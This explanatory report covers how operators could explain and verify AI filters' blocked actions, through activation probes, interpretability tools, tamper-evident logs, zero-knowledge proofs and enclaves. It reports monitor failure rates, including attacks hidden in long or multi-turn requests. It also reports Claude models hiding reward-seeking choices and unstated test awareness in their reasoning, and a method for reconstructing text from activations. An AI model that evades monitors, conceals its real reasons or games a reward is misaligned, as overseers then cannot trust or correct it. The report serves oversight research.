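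Mistaken blocks are probably much easier to check because they are common. If an operator claims that 5% of its reviewer model's denials are wrong, an auditor who draws 100 denials at random should find about five mistakes. If she finds 30, the claim is almost certainly false. She has to read only those 100 cases, or just the part of each that concerns the denial. The operator's summary is then good enough for most purposes, as long as she draws the cases herself from a complete list.

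Neither a sample nor a total is enough for one person's dispute, but the person can often supply the relevant words herself. Anna, for example, could supply the message in which she asked for her biopsy report to be sent.

### Who may read an ordinary conversation

Outside a lawsuit, a company's own policy mostly determines who reads a conversation and how long the company keeps it. The major companies revise these policies often, and the terms described here were published in 2025.

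OpenAI committed to erasing deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it had already de-identified them or had to keep them for security or legal reasons. The 2025 preservation order fell under the legal exception. Authorised staff and contractors could read conversations to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. OpenAI's brief to Stein describes a stricter rule for one study of a million de-identified messages, in which no one on the research team was allowed to read any of them.

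Anthropic also set a 30-day limit on keeping conversations that users deleted, but it kept conversations for up to five years if the user had agreed to their use in training. The limit was two years for text that it had flagged as breaking its rules. By default its staff could not read a conversation, but they could if the user sent it as feedback or if Anthropic needed to enforce its rules. A person is therefore more likely to read a message that a classifier has flagged by mistake than one it has not flagged.

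Google was the most direct about human readers. It told users of its Gemini apps that reviewers, including contractors, read some conversations, and advised them not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Google kept reviewed conversations for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deleted their history.

Business customers generally got stronger terms. Google promised paying Workspace customers that nobody outside their organisation would review their Gemini conversations without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic offered some developers zero data retention, under which the company does not store requests and answers after processing them. The preservation order did not cover OpenAI's zero-retention customers or its Enterprise and Edu accounts.

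These contracts restrict the AI company but don't stop an employer from keeping its own log of what its staff's agents do. If the AI company has stored nothing, no court can order it to hand over the conversation, but its staff also can't look up why a classifier blocked a request. The customer would have to supply the request herself, and if she had kept no copy, she would have only the notice she received at the time.

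## Explanations drawn from a model's internal activity

A company that stores no conversations could still keep a few numbers from the moment its software blocked a request. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each stage of its computation. Small programs can search these lists for signs of a subject or an intention. The company might explain a block by reporting what the program detected, without showing anyone what the user wrote. That would work only if the detection helps explain the block and the stored numbers don't reveal the text.

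### How a probe turns activations into a block

The simplest program of this kind is a probe, a small classifier that its developers train to detect one property, such as a request for help with hacking. They collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, run them all through the language model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until it separates the two groups. The basic version calculates

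score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1.

A real activation vector has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an operator has trained a probe to detect medical data leaving the user's control, with w = (1.5, −1.0) and b = −1.0, and blocks any action that scores above 0.7. When Anna's assistant drafts its email to Dr Hale, the activations are h = (2.0, 0.5). The total is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, which gives a score of about 0.82, so the software blocks the email. A differently worded draft with h = (1.0, 0.5) would have had a total of 0 and a score of 0.5, and the software would have let it through.

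A score of 0.82 places the email on the probe's own scale, where someone chose the threshold. It doesn't by itself mean there is an 82% chance that the email is a leak.

### Probes for Gemini and Claude

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes Google now runs on its products. Security experts supplied the training examples of attacks and picked harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Other harmless examples came from ordinary coding and chat traffic with personal details removed. The researchers also wrote artificial conversations, some of which turned malicious over several messages.

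They compared several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job. The table gives three of the results. The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean. The selected probe, which the researchers chose for further tests, calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Test set | Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
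|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Harmless request flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Harmless request flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | Harmless request flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Attack missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long requests | Attack missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Attack missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

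The averaging probe failed on long requests because one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code barely changes the average. The selected probe did much better and cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model, because Gemini already calculates the activations while answering. When the researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than that of either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

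The researchers set each probe's threshold with a formula that weighted the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. They considered occasional false alarms on harmless security questions acceptable. When a probe wrongly flags a security student's question, the error therefore reflects a decision about people like her as well as a technical mistake, and an explanation that left out the weights would hide that decision.

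Anthropic uses a probe for a different subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built one on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on artificial conversations that Anthropic had generated from a written set of rules, using about a quarter of them because more made no difference. Another classifier, a version of Claude, supplied the labels. During training they averaged the probe's totals over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not flag a whole conversation.

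For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The combined score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic tested this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe passed on.

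The whole system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which a language model read everything. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rise in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured on 5,000 conversations for Anthropic's first version. Their two intermediate designs used more computing power than the final system but refused slightly less often, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.05% is not an error rate, because nobody reports how many of the flagged exchanges deserved it. The researchers do mention that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

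### What a score explains

A score accounts exactly for the filter's decision. The software blocked Anna's email because its score of 0.82 was above the threshold of 0.7, and anyone with the activations and the weights can recalculate that score. An official could also test the probe the way the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores, by replacing Dr Hale's address with one at Anna's own hospital, running the model again and comparing the scores.

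The probe's result is a weak explanation, though. It shows only that the activations resembled those of the examples labelled as leaks more than those of the others. It doesn't identify the fact that made the difference or a rule that Anna broke, because the probe contains no rules. AudAgent's explanations include both.

Some probes can at least show which part of the text raised their score. The selected Gemini probe takes its score from one run of ten tokens, so software could highlight them for the user, who wrote the text or can already read it. The highlight could mislead, because the activations at each token also depend on everything before it. The highlighted words might be "send it now" when the sentence that mattered was three paragraphs earlier. Companies that keep their notices vague for security reasons would also be reluctant to point to the passage.

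With two stages, a truthful notice also has to record which one decided. In Google's system, a high enough score blocks the request without any language model reading the text, so no rationale exists. Anthropic's system combines the scores from both stages. Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the second classifier scores it at −2. The combined score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.75. If the threshold were 0.5, the software would refuse the request even though the second classifier, the only component that could be asked for a reason in words, had scored it as harmless.

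Whether a probe flags a request also depends partly on chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on their validation data, because the versions varied considerably. A request close to the threshold might have passed under another version trained on the same examples.

One might instead explain a score by showing the user the training examples closest to her request. She could then argue that the resemblance was superficial. But Google's harmless training examples include real users' messages, and showing those could expose other people.

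### Finding out what the model used

A probe can also detect information that the model encodes but never uses. This doesn't affect explanations of the filter, which acts on the probe's score either way. But it can mislead an investigator who wants to know why an agent acted, because the probe might find traces of "confidential" in the activations of an agent that sent the file for some other reason. To show that a concept influenced the behaviour, researchers have to change the concept inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

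Explaining a decision from a model's internal activity first requires finding the concepts in that activity. A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The features aren't specified in advance, so someone has to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most strongly. An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to one output, using gradients, which measure how much a small change in a feature would shift that output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these tools "don't speak for themselves".

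*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A log would show both numbers but not why Claude's answer differed from the tool's. An attribution graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while Claude was reading the question, and that it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Claude had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. The graph estimates influence without changing any features, so a stricter test would suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the answer became 492.

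*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports many tests of that stricter kind. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of saying each word in its vocabulary, now or later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a fixed map for each layer. Applying the map to a new activation gives a ranked list of the words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

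When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped only the component of the activations that stood for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also checked whether the "ant" component had simply introduced the number 6. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the numbers, which suggests that Claude identified the animal first and then used it to find the answer.

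Another of their experiments showed that a word can appear on such a list without influencing what the model does. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same replacement and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. So if "leak" appeared on the list when an agent sent a file, that alone would not show that the agent sent it in order to leak it.

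The lens also finds only concepts that have a one-word name. When Claude read search results containing planted instructions, "prompt" and "injection" appeared as separate entries, and a reader had to put them together. The list also doesn't show how its words are related, so "surgeon", "sister" and "secret" would not reveal who was keeping what from whom. Much of what a model does bypasses these representations. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude still interacted normally when the researchers prevented it from using them, but it lost its more complex reasoning.

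### Descriptions in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in whole sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation vector and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards them according to how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. After training, the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

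The researchers tested whether the descriptions mattered by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

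The researchers' most useful case was an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned Russian long before the first plausible cue in the user's message, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, which no transcript would show, and found foreign questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

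The same descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a king the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred from one token to the next were more often true. A researcher looking for ideas to test can still use these descriptions, but they are a poor basis for telling Anna why her assistant did something, since she would want the specific details.

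Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal because a description can be enough to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. An earlier result supports their objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

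A description may also repeat what anyone could infer from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions added nothing to what a model could work out from the input alone. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence against this. It used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Descriptions of their activations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The hints might have helped a good guesser, but the result is hard to explain if the descriptions only copy nearby text.

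The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were often millions of tokens long.

### The model's own account of its reasons

Reading a model's chain of thought takes far less work than any of this, and its sentences can include a specific fact and rule. Researchers also test it by intervention. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to a model's written reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. An answer that stays the same despite an added mistake probably did not depend on the reasoning. Answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and very little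 for others, and on most of the tasks larger models' reasoning was less faithful.

By 2025 many companies were training models to reason at length before answering, and researchers tested these models with hints. They add a remark to an exam question, such as that the user thinks the answer is B, and if the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one such study found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without this training, though it tried only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions without planting hints, such as different lines of argument for the same answer to logically opposed questions. It also found the reasoning models more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

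The problem persists in newer models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

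The researchers also compared how often Opus 4.6 wrote that it was being tested with how often the descriptions indicated that it had recognised the test. The descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 kinds of test, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote it down. To check for false alarms, the researchers looked at 50 ordinary coding sessions and found such mentions in two, both of which were about designing tests. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning mentioned the test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and apparently missed the relevant part.

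Neither stated reasoning nor internal readings are therefore reliable enough to take on trust. Stated reasoning can leave out what caused the action, and *Lie to Me* cites earlier work in which models seemed faithful but omitted key factors, to an extent that varied sharply between model families. Internal readings can contain invented details and miss passages. Both are good for suggesting a cause, which an evaluator can test by changing it. For a blocked action, this rarely requires access to the model's internals, because the suspected cause is usually in the input. Internal readings are more useful when the cause lies outside the record, as it did with the Russian answers.

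### Recovering the text from the numbers

Giving an auditor a model's activations while withholding the conversation isn't safe, because the text can be recovered from the activations even though a person can't read them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different texts produce different activations in transformer language models, and reports that billions of comparisons on six models found no two texts with the same activations. It also presents SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations in time proportional to the input's length.

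*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains why this is feasible. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. An attacker with a copy of the model can try every possible first token until the vector matches, keep that token, and go on to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, this takes at most 50 million attempts. Guessing the whole text at once would take up to 50,000^1,000 attempts.

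The attacker needs both the model and a vector for every position. Anna's surgeon would not have the model if it belonged to a company that keeps its models private, but the company's staff would, and anyone can get a model that is open for download. A single vector is harder to recover text from, but it could still confirm a guess, because running the right sentence through the model would produce the same numbers. Embeddings usually come from a different model that condenses a whole passage into one list, like the 768 numbers that Clio stores for each summary. The proof doesn't settle what can be recovered from embeddings, so an operator shouldn't assume that they are anonymous.

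A company that promised to delete conversations but kept every activation for later audits would still hold the conversations. So would a court or regulator that received activations instead of transcripts.

Simple probes make it possible to share less activation data. An auditor could repeat the averaging probe's calculation using only the mean of all the activation vectors, because averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average. But this probe missed 99.1% of attacks inside long requests, and the better designs need more of the detail that averaging removes.

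Descriptions in words can disclose more than the transcript does. Descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method sometimes quoted the input directly, and they revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the text only implied. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of English essays reveal which of nine native languages the writer speaks. If Anna's assistant ran under such a tool, a description might mention cancer or distrust of her surgeon, neither of which she wrote about. The description might also be wrong, and a record about her health would then contain a false detail.

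A probe's score reveals much less about a conversation than the activations it is computed from. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, can take only 101 values, far too few to reconstruct a message. The main risk is that the score's name can reveal the subject of the message, as a reason code can. At full precision, a score could also confirm a guess, because someone with the model and the probe could run a suspected sentence and compare the digits. A separate score for every token would make that much easier.

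| What the operator shares | What it explains | What it can disclose | Who could reasonably receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "flagged" | That the probe's score passed the threshold | Little, unless the category is itself sensitive | The user; others if the label is neutral |
| Rounded score and threshold | How close the decision was | The category, and a weak check on a guess | The user, an auditor |
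| The passage that scored highest | Where the probe reacted | The user's own words | The user |
| Word list or description of activations | A possible cause, to be tested | Quotations, inferred traits and false claims about the person | Researchers who could already read the transcript |
| Activations for every token | Enough to repeat the calculation | The exact text, to anyone with the model | Nobody who may not read the conversation |

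Anna could safely receive the first three. A log of the rounded score, the threshold and the probe version would let her see later how close the decision had been, but she would have to trust the operator's score. To check it, an outsider would need either activations that contain the conversation or a proof that the operator ran the agreed probe on them.

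## Proofs and sealed computers that let a decision be checked unread

An operator that tells Anna her email scored 0.82 might have changed the score after calculating it, used a different probe or made the number up. Cryptography can expose each of these without letting an outsider read the email. Signed records reveal later changes, while zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can show which calculation produced a result.

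### One record among a million

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. The same text always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string. If the operator publishes the hash of a record, it can't later pass off an altered record as the original.

A plain hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. If a record held only the recipient's address, Dr Hale's colleagues could hash every address in their hospital's directory and look for a match. The software prevents this by adding a long random value to the record before hashing it, so nobody can test a guess without that value.

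A hash tree lets the operator publish a single hash for all its decisions instead of one for each. Suppose it has 1,048,576 records. The software joins the hashes of each consecutive pair of records and hashes the result, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains after 20 rounds in all. The operator signs the root with its private key and publishes it.

To prove later that a record was in the tree, the operator gives the auditor the record, its random value and one neighbouring hash from each round. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the published root. The proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A log of a billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The auditor receives only hashes of the other records, so she cannot read them.

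Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already uses such trees to protect the certificates that identify secure websites, and *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same approach for agents' actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds and tests a log of this kind. For each action, the log stores what the model proposed, which checks evaluated the proposal and their verdicts, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the chain of thought, partly for privacy.

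Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, which fixes the order of the records. The software periodically builds a tree and writes its root to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Without an outside copy of the root, the operator could alter a record, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes signed receipts for single policy decisions and acknowledges that its system has no public witness. An operator of such a system could show Anna one version of the log and a regulator another, and neither would notice unless they compared versions.

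In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting copy, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action, and the blockchain entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions, so overhead is no great obstacle to keeping such a log. Searching the log's fixed fields for the verdicts of checks returned only correct results, whereas about one in 77 results of a plain text search was correct.

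If an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, though, he can add false entries from then on. The published roots protect only what the software had already recorded.

### Opening some fields and keeping others closed

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each record with a separate key, so an operator can open three records out of a thousand for an auditor. But the auditor then sees each opened record in full, which in Anna's case would include the draft email. The unencrypted part shows the tool's name and the time of the action.

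*Mandato* (2026) describes a finer method, in which the log stores sensitive values from a tool call, such as an address, only as hashes. The log also records the exact version of the rules, the outcome and the result of each condition the software tested. The operator can reveal a hashed value later if somebody needs it.

An operator could treat every field in this way. Suppose Anna's record has six: the time, the rule, the outcome, the recipient, the attachment and her message. The software adds a separate 32-byte random value to each field, hashes each field with its value, and then hashes the six results together to make the entry for the tree. An auditor receives the first three fields with their random values, and only the hashes of the other three. She can recalculate the entry and follow it up to the root. The three random values, three field hashes and 20 path hashes she receives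 total 832 bytes, not counting the three short fields.

She then knows which rule blocked an action and when, and that the operator has not rewritten the record since publishing the root. She learns nothing about Dr Hale or the biopsy unless the rule's name reveals the subject.

*Mandato* presents the hashes as a way to meet the GDPR's requirement to keep no more personal data than necessary, since the operator can prove a value later without storing everybody's data in bulk. Anna could also use them to show that her message is the one the software recorded, even after the operator has deleted its copy, if she keeps the message and its random value. A customer whose AI company stores no conversations could otherwise offer only her own account of what she wrote.

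A court order like the one for ChatGPT's conversations could undo the protection that Agent Flight Recorder gives to undisclosed records. The scheme derives the keys for a batch of records from one batch key, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance by subpoena, can open every record in the batch. The records the operator hasn't disclosed are therefore protected only while it controls what it hands over.

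### Proving a calculation on hidden input

A signed log protects a recorded score from undetected changes, even if the operator invented the score. An auditor could check the score by repeating the calculation, but she would need the email. A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets her verify that a stated calculation on hidden input gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the input. If the statement is false, the operator has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

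*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan and has reason to give an explanation the applicant can't contest. Because the bank keeps its model secret, it could make the decision with one model and explain it with a more innocuous one. It could also adjust the settings of the explanation method until the result looked harmless.

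In this system, the bank first publishes a commitment to its model. The commitment, like a hash with a random value, fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that it used the agreed method to compute the explanation from the committed model.

The software uses LIME, a common method for explaining a single decision. It generates 300 slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The explanation lists the five factors that carry the most weight in that formula. Since the choice of copies can change the explanation, the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which copies the software generates.

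If her application falls far short of the bank's requirements, the model may refuse all 300 copies, and the formula then explains nothing. A second version, BorderLIME, first searches for a similar application that would get the opposite outcome and explains the decision there. The Court of Justice suggested a comparable explanation for credit ratings.

The table gives the costs of both versions and of proving one pass through a much larger language model with a system called zkLLM. The last row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

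| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME explanation | under 1,000 | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| BorderLIME explanation | under 1,000 | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| One pass through Llama-2-7B | about 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 2.36 seconds | 183 KB |

The customer can check the proof almost instantly, and the bank does nearly all the computation. But Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 16 units, far smaller than any language model, and each explanation still took over a minute on a server with 64 processors.

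In ExpProof, the customer knows her own data and the bank hides the model. For Anna's block, the operator would hide her message from the auditor as well. The proof would refer to the message's hash in the signed log and show that the committed model outputs "block" when given the message with that hash. Without the link to the logged hash, the operator could produce a valid proof about a message it had made up.

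### How long a language model takes

A language model runs a complete pass through its layers for every token it writes. The quick first check in Claude Code's auto mode gives a one-word answer, so it might need only one pass, which would take several minutes to prove for a model the size of Llama-2-7B. The models that review agents' actions in commercial products are probably larger. Even at the speed for Llama-2-7B, proving a 100-token rationale would take about 11 hours, and the proof would show only that the model wrote the rationale, which might still misstate the reason for the decision.

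Other reported proving times are longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites a different system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of the same size. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The 23-day figure may be too high, since *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that a company can reuse its commitment to a model's weights in later audits.

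Researchers are trying to shorten this. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layers so that many machines can work on it at once, and each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much lighter proof that takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. It relies on assumptions about how models behave rather than the usual cryptographic assumptions, and it includes some of the model's activations and weights. This could suit Anna if she wanted to check how her own message was handled, but it is less suitable for an auditor who must not learn what she wrote.

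A probe's own arithmetic is only a few thousand multiplications, so it is relatively easy to prove. That proof would show that the score of 0.82 follows from a certain list of activations, but the operator could have chosen the activations to suit the score. To connect them to Anna's email, the proof also has to include the model's calculations up to the layer the probe reads, which take far more computation.

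The result of a fixed rule is much easier to prove. If Anna's software compares the recipient with a list of 50 approved addresses, the proof covers 50 comparisons and some hashing. An operator that expects outsiders to check its decisions therefore has a practical reason to use fixed rules wherever they work.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank with a valid ExpProof proof could still have trained its model to discriminate while giving innocuous explanations. A proof of how the bank trained the model would make that harder. *zkLLMPoT* estimates how long such proofs would take for models of 0.125 to 13 billion weights, but only by timing each type of operation on artificial data and adding up the results. Even a full proof of training would not establish whether the training data was fair.

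### Sealing the computer instead

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs an agreed program on data the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also hashes the loaded program and signs the hash with a key derived from the built-in key, a procedure called attestation.

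Two parties who don't trust each other can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they agreed on. Each then sends its data encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. An enclave will run even a program that copies its input to an outside address, so the parties need to read the program's source code or trust somebody who has.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave on Amazon's cloud to test a model whose owner and auditor keep secrets from each other. The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. The enclave publishes one overall result, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test. A user who later sends a request to a model in an enclave can check that it is the model that passed the test.

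Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. It correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Most of the slowdown came from the ordinary processors, since the same setup without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens a second.

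*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that graphics processors with built-in enclaves slow the calculation by less than 5%. Such an enclave can therefore check a language model's decision at close to normal speed, while a zero-knowledge proof might take hours.

In return, the parties have to trust the hardware. A dishonest manufacturer could sign a false hash. Researchers have also found that some kinds of enclave leak information through outward signs such as timing, and that others fail when someone tampers with the chip or its memory. Users can reject chips whose internal software lacks the latest fix, but this doesn't help if a transcript has already leaked. Schnabl and colleagues note that running an audit on several makers' chips would let each party choose which result to believe, but would make secrecy worse, because one broken enclave would be enough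 to expose the data.

### Two pilots by OpenMined

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, free software that lets organisations run joint calculations on data they don't share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's first enclave pilot for AI testing, which took place in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The pilot ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Both organisations read and approved all the code, and only the researcher who had proposed the test saw the result. The process took 28 minutes with everybody on one call, and computation took 71 seconds of that.

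OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that that pilot protected nothing secret. In the next pilot, which did protect secrets, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model that fitted on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts.

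*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the responses either. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses to the MLCommons prompts.

The technical report is more cautious. The original plan let each side hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved operations that can't send data out. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary operations that the team could not replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, although its source code is public. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup.

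Google therefore owned the model, hosted the computer and took part in the checking. The evaluators were better protected than they would have been by a contract alone, but they still had to trust Google, the party most likely to benefit from seeing the prompts. If an operator checked its own blocked actions in this way, Anna would likewise have to trust the operator. She would be better off if an independent organisation hosted the enclave and verified the attestation.

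Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. That much effort is tolerable for an investigation or a yearly audit, but not for each blocked email. Once the parties approve a program, however, they could run it on thousands of records.

Some companies already use enclaves in regular services. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that medical AI models can now run on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had built a platform with Intel and Nvidia for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes Apple users' AI requests.

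### Asking questions about a transcript nobody opens

The pilots protected prompts and weights, but a blocked action would require protecting a transcript. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that could do this. One party puts a confidential document into an enclave, others send questions about it, and a language model inside answers them. An auditor could ask about Anna's transcript, "Did the user ask for this file to go to this recipient?" and receive only "yes" or "no".

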